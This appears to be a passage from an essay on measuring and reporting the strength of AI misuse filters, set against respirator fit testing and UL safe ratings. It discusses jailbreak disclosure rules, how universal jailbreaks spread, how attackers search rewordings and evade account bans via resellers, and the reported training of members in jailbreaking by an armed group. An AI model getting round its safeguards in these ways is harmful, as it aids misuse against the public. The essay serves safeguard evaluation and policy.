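The invented statement therefore gives only an overall range for coverage. The company could give a regulator the list of uninspected routes, and name a route publicly after fixing it. Some exclusions still have to be public. For example, someone who uses the model on another company's platform needs to know that the rating doesn't apply there, even though attackers can read this too.

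The other lines reveal much less. An attacker learns little from knowing that two attacks succeeded in 150,000 queries, unless the company also publishes the attacks. FAR.AI published its counts and costs but removed details that could enable misuse, and gave the AI companies the full report first. SecureBio reports only summary statistics from its private tests, which also prevents developers from training their models to pass particular tasks.

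Attackers can look for weak safeguards themselves, and FAR.AI's results suggest that this can require few resources. Most buyers have neither the skill nor the permission to run such tests, so keeping ratings secret probably leaves them worse informed than attackers. A published comparison could still save attackers some searching by showing which company's safeguards are weakest.

More detail can become safe to publish with time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that researchers keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want an independent body to publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. A similar body has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave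 runs FAR.AI, whose work would benefit from looser secrecy rules, but the proposal would still protect the information most useful to an attacker.

Security may not be the only reason for the current secrecy. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also expresses doubt that avoiding dangerous disclosures fully explains why companies reveal so little about their biological tests.

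Publishing too little about safety tests can also cause problems for a company. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, doubts about its safeguards reached US officials informally, and the officials had to improvise, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the government to shut down access to the model within days of launch. A dated statement of what testers had tried, for how long and with what success would have let officials compare the new claim with earlier results.

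## Where the comparison with masks fails

People who want dangerous help from an AI system try to get past its filter, and they can learn from each refusal or copy what worked for somebody else. Dust doesn't do this to a respirator, so the comparison with masks makes AI filters look too safe in this respect. It makes them look too weak in another, because the company can respond by retraining its filter, which no manufacturer can do to a mask that someone is already wearing.

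### Particles don't learn

A mask's leak is stable enough that one measurement can stay useful for years. *Annual N95 respirator fit-testing* estimates that someone who passes a fit test probably has less than a 0.5% chance of failing with the same respirator within three years. Of the 55 failures in its records, 35% were followed by a pass with the same model, so some of the failures were probably due to chance. The fit still varies each time someone puts a respirator on, as noted in the foundry study, but a wearer whose fit factor ranges between 150 and 1,000 passes every time.

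A respirator's filter material wears out at a rate hospitals can measure. In *N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirator Reuse, Extended Use, and Filtration Efficiency*, 1.8% of respirators filtered out less than 95% of particles after one shift, 10% after two and 29% after three. Hospitals can use figures like these to decide when to throw a respirator away.

An AI filter can become much weaker overnight, without being changed, when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Schneier made this objection to software security ratings in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* (2001), where he expected them to become obsolete "within months, if not weeks". Attackers also become more skilled. Davies says that over two years, the AI Security Institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences.

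Average penetration is also misleading when an attacker can search for a rewording that works. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets past a classifier and keeps working after someone finds it. A tester who draws rewordings at random will report a penetration of 0.1%. An attacker who learns nothing from refusals will need about 1,000 tries on average to find it, and one who does learn will need fewer. Once they find it, nearly all of their requests will succeed. For attackers who search, an evaluator should measure how long the search takes.

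### When the wearer doesn't care about the fit

A worker bagging silica wants the respirator to seal because the worker's own lungs are at risk, whereas someone misusing an AI system wants the filter to fail. Masks worn to protect other people, which public health agencies call *source control*, fall between these cases because the wearer is the source of the harm and someone else breathes in what leaks out. Surgical masks have always had this purpose, and governments extended it to whole populations during the COVID-19 pandemic.

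When a mask is meant to protect others, people don't always wear it well, or at all. Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues (2021), in *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*, compared a phone survey with what observers saw in villages, markets and public transport in one rural area. In 76% of survey answers, people said they always wore a mask in public, but only about 5% of the people observed wore one correctly. Most of those observed were alone, when a mask protects nobody else, but even on public transport only 15% wore one correctly. *Prevalence of unmasked and improperly masked behavior in indoor public areas* reports far higher mask use in shops in Louisville, Kentucky, where observers found that 96% of visitors wore a mask and 86% wore it properly.

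The Kenyan result suggests that asking chatbot users whether they switched to another product because of a refusal may not produce reliable answers. People misreport even their mask use, which others can see, so users with something to hide are unlikely to report their use of AI accurately.

Chiera and colleagues also tested their eight masks in different positions on the plastic head. Leakage was highest when the mask's upper edge sat on the tip of the nose, and usually lowest when the ear loops were gathered behind the neck. But how easily air passed through the material mattered more than how the mask was worn. A mask designer can therefore protect other people to some extent even if the wearer puts the mask on carelessly.

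It is difficult to rate how well a mask blocks its wearer's coughs and breath. *A comparison of performance metrics for cloth face masks as source control* (Lindsley, Blachere and colleagues, 2021) tested masks on a manikin that coughed out salt particles. A medical procedure mask whose material stopped 80% of particles in a sealed test stopped 56% of the cough. A cotton mask whose material stopped only 19% did nearly as well, at 52%, because it fitted more tightly and the cough particles were larger than those in the sealed test. Among the cloth masks, no other measurement, including fit factors, explained more than 44% of the variation in how well they blocked coughs and breath.

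Some respirators have an exhalation valve, which makes breathing out more comfortable but lets exhaled air bypass the filter. This raised fears that infected wearers would breathe virus straight into the room. In *Filtering Facepiece Respirators with an Exhalation Valve*, Portnoff, Schall and colleagues (2020) tested 13 models and found that they could reduce the wearer's emissions about as well as surgical masks or better. An unfiltered route may therefore matter less than it seems to.

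But a careless mask wearer is still very different from an attacker. An infected shopper gains nothing when virus escapes beside the nose, and won't try to make the mask leak more. Source control is a fair model of ordinary AI users, who take whatever route is convenient. A shopper who cut holes in the mask would be more like an attacker, but other people could see the holes.

### A leak that other people can copy

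A badly fitting respirator harms the person wearing it, whereas a universal jailbreak can work for anyone who has a copy. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) describes a similar difference between door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. Someone who finds a flaw in an electronic hotel lock may be able to make a card that opens every door, and publish the method so others can do the same.

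This changes the risk even if the average stays the same. Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 5% chance of a bad fit. About 500 will get one, and the number will rarely be more than 50 above or below that. Now suppose 10,000 people would misuse an AI system if they could, and there is a 5% chance this year that somebody publishes a jailbreak they can all use. The average is again 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. As Schneier points out, insurers face the same contrast between house fires and floods, though people who write jailbreaks, unlike floods, adapt to defences.

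Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, divides the work of breaking a system into the hours needed to discover a weakness (D), to engineer an attack that uses it (E) and to run the attack (X). If n people share one attack, then

average hours per person = (D + E) / n + X

A lone attacker who spends 40 hours finding a weakness, 10 hours building the attack and 6 minutes running it needs just over 50 hours in total. If 1,000 people share the attack and each runs it once, the average is 9 minutes per person. Readers of a red-team report that gives only the total can't tell this jailbreak from one that takes an expert 50 hours every time, which would be far less dangerous.

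Organised groups already copy jailbreaks. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, cites research reporting that the jihadist group Boko Haram has used language models to work on explosives and has trained members across its cells to jailbreak the models.

Yee adds that even saying only how long a break took can help the next attacker, who learns that a weakness exists and roughly how hard it is to exploit. This is an argument against publishing red-team hours at all, but it seems weak for AI, because attackers already assume that chatbots have jailbreaks, and knowing the time saves them far less work than a copy of the prompt would.

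### When partial help is useless

Inhaled dust adds up, so a mask that halves the concentration halves the dose and leaves the wearer better off. Some AI misuse also works this way. Each fraudulent message that a filter stops is one that nobody receives, so the average share that gets through is a good measure of the harm.

A weapon that takes ten steps to make is different, because nine good answers may be useless without the tenth. For such a process, two filters with the same average can give very different protection:

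| Filter | Average share of answers that get through | Chance of getting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer gets through half the time, independently | 50% | 0.1% |
| Half of attackers get every answer, and the rest get none | 50% | 50% |

Both filters look poor on average, but the first would stop nearly everyone who needed all ten answers and had one try at each. But if attackers could try each question five times, 73% of them would get all ten answers. An attacker who already knew nine of the steps would need only one answer, and would get it on the first try half the time.

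The average can therefore make a filter look too weak or too strong. Evaluators of weapons-related safeguards would do better to count completed sets of answers, as Anthropic's bounties do, and report how many retries they allowed and how much the attacker knew at the start.

### Repairs and bans

AI filters have one advantage over masks: a company can improve a classifier everywhere it is in use, while wearers have to adjust or replace leaking masks one at a time. Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks, report them and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

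What matters then is how long a jailbreak goes on working. If the company repairs each one before somebody finds the next, the filter is open for this share of the time:

share of time open = days to repair / (days to find + days to repair)

Suppose attackers take 60 days to find a jailbreak, and the company takes 6 days to notice and repair it. Attackers can then bypass the filter 9% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find a jailbreak would cut this to 5%, while keeping the original filter but repairing it in one day would cut it to under 2%. The calculation resembles the one for a worker who takes off a respirator for part of a shift. This calculation suits fraud better than weapons, because a complete set of weapon instructions obtained on the first day remains useful after the repair.

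Repairs also make test results harder to interpret. Once the company fixes a weakness that took 50 hours to find, the result describes a system that no longer exists. Yee concludes that only repeated red teaming can show how the effort of finding one flaw relates to the effort of finding the next. If successive flaws take 50, 90 and 200 hours to find, they are probably becoming scarce, but if each takes about 50, the repairs have hardly made the next attack more difficult.

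Companies can also ban people who misuse their models. Gleave considers bans weak for now, because resellers make it cheap to get another account. For example, Anthropic doesn't allow accounts from China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If an attack takes 2,000 blocked queries and the company bans an account after 20, the attacker needs 100 accounts. Those would cost $500 at $5 each, but $5,000 if each required a $50 deposit. A red team whose accounts are exempt from bans won't account for this cost and will make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

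### Which attackers does a red team represent?

Faces vary, but a laboratory can measure them and recruit a suitable panel. Researchers can also use large sets of records to find out whom the available respirators don't fit. *Retrospective evaluation of factors affecting successful fit testing of respiratory protective equipment* covers 5,604 health workers in 47 English hospitals, who tried up to five respirator designs. Asian staff accounted for 20% of first attempts and 27% of fifth attempts, which suggests that the designs fitted them somewhat less often.

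Testers have no such population to sample for AI misuse. Nobody has a list of the people who want to build a weapon with a chatbot, and the people who volunteer for a bounty may differ from them in skill, patience and motive. Attackers also differ from one area of harm to another. FAR.AI tested each area separately partly because, as Cognitive Revolution explains, people who write ransomware rarely build bombs.

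Copying jailbreaks makes this problem smaller in one respect. If one expert can supply a jailbreak to everyone else, the average attacker's skill at finding them doesn't matter much. An evaluator could pay the best people available to find an attack, which would measure Yee's D and E, and then time how long novices need to get usable answers with it, which would measure X. The novices could represent a broad public reasonably well, but the evaluator should report the experts' skills and tools in detail because they couldn't represent all experts.

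### Would a safe be a better comparison?

Safe ratings already describe the attacker. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing organisation that began with electrical equipment in the 1890s, hires skilled safecrackers to attack sample safes. In *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*, Tan (1999), a member of the hacker group L0pht, proposed rating computer security in the same way. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), known as UL 687, depend on the tools, the minutes and the sides of the safe that the testers attack:

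| Tools allowed | Attack on door and front only | Attack on door and body |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | TL-15, TL-30 | TL-15X6, TL-30X6 |
| Tools and cutting torches | TRTL-30 | TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 |
| Tools, torches and explosives | none | TXTL-60X6 |

The first number is the time limit in minutes. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says that two testers work on the safe and that the limit applies to net working time. Another UL standard, for gun safes, also defines what counts as a break-in. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, the lowest level of the test gives one technician five minutes with hand tools. The two higher levels last ten minutes, and the size of the hole that counts as a break-in falls from six square inches to two as the tools improve.

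Safe lock ratings distinguish expert attackers from non-experts. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, considers the ratings' descriptions of attackers far more sophisticated than their equivalents in computer security. A Group 1 lock should hold out for at least 20 hours against an expert trying to work out the combination, while a Group 2 lock is meant to stop only non-experts. Most commercial safes have Group 2 locks or worse, so an expert may be able to open a very solid safe through its lock without leaving a trace.

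Much of this suits AI red teaming better than anything in a mask standard does. The testers are hostile and adapt as they go, and the rating specifies their tools, their time and what counts as success. Gleave's estimates would fit that format. He says a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model.

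A safe's rating in minutes is useful partly because a burglar has to leave before somebody arrives. Tan saw that this doesn't hold for computers, where an unnoticed intruder has unlimited time. US rules for storing the most tightly controlled drugs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, allow for this difference. A safe must withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, but 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry, which leaves no evidence, and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. Similarly, an AI safeguard that takes 40 hours to break protects much better if the company usually notices an attack within 10 hours than if it never does.

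Ratings for safes aren't guarantees either. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry may take an hour or more to open in the field, because the testers work in ideal conditions. A new tool could also make any rating too high. The comparison with safes also fails where the comparison with masks does, because opening one safe doesn't open the others. Schneier asked what would happen to a server with a perfect score of 10 after someone published an easy way in, since "the effort to replicate it is effectively zero". Yee answers that a score can still be meaningful if it measures an attacker's resources, although it has to change when the attack becomes public.

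Masks remain a better comparison than safes for users who aren't attacking the filter. UL's safe ratings don't need to measure how often a safe keeps out its owner, because the owner has the combination. An AI filter has to classify strangers by what they write, and it misclassifies some of them. When Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. Mask standards address this kind of burden on ordinary users by limiting breathing resistance, and safe ratings have no equivalent.

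Masks are also a better comparison than safes for routes that a filter doesn't inspect. A safe's sides are fixed and easy to count, though UL separates safes tested only at the front from those tested on the body as well. A mask's gaps depend on the wearer's face and how they put the mask on, much as an AI product's uninspected routes depend on how the company and its customers set it up. Schneier thought the biggest problem with firewalls in 2001 was how people configured them, not how manufacturers built them. Strengthening one part of a mask can also increase leakage elsewhere, unlike strengthening a safe's door. Denser mask material sends more air around the edge, and a stricter AI filter may similarly send more people to models that have no filter.
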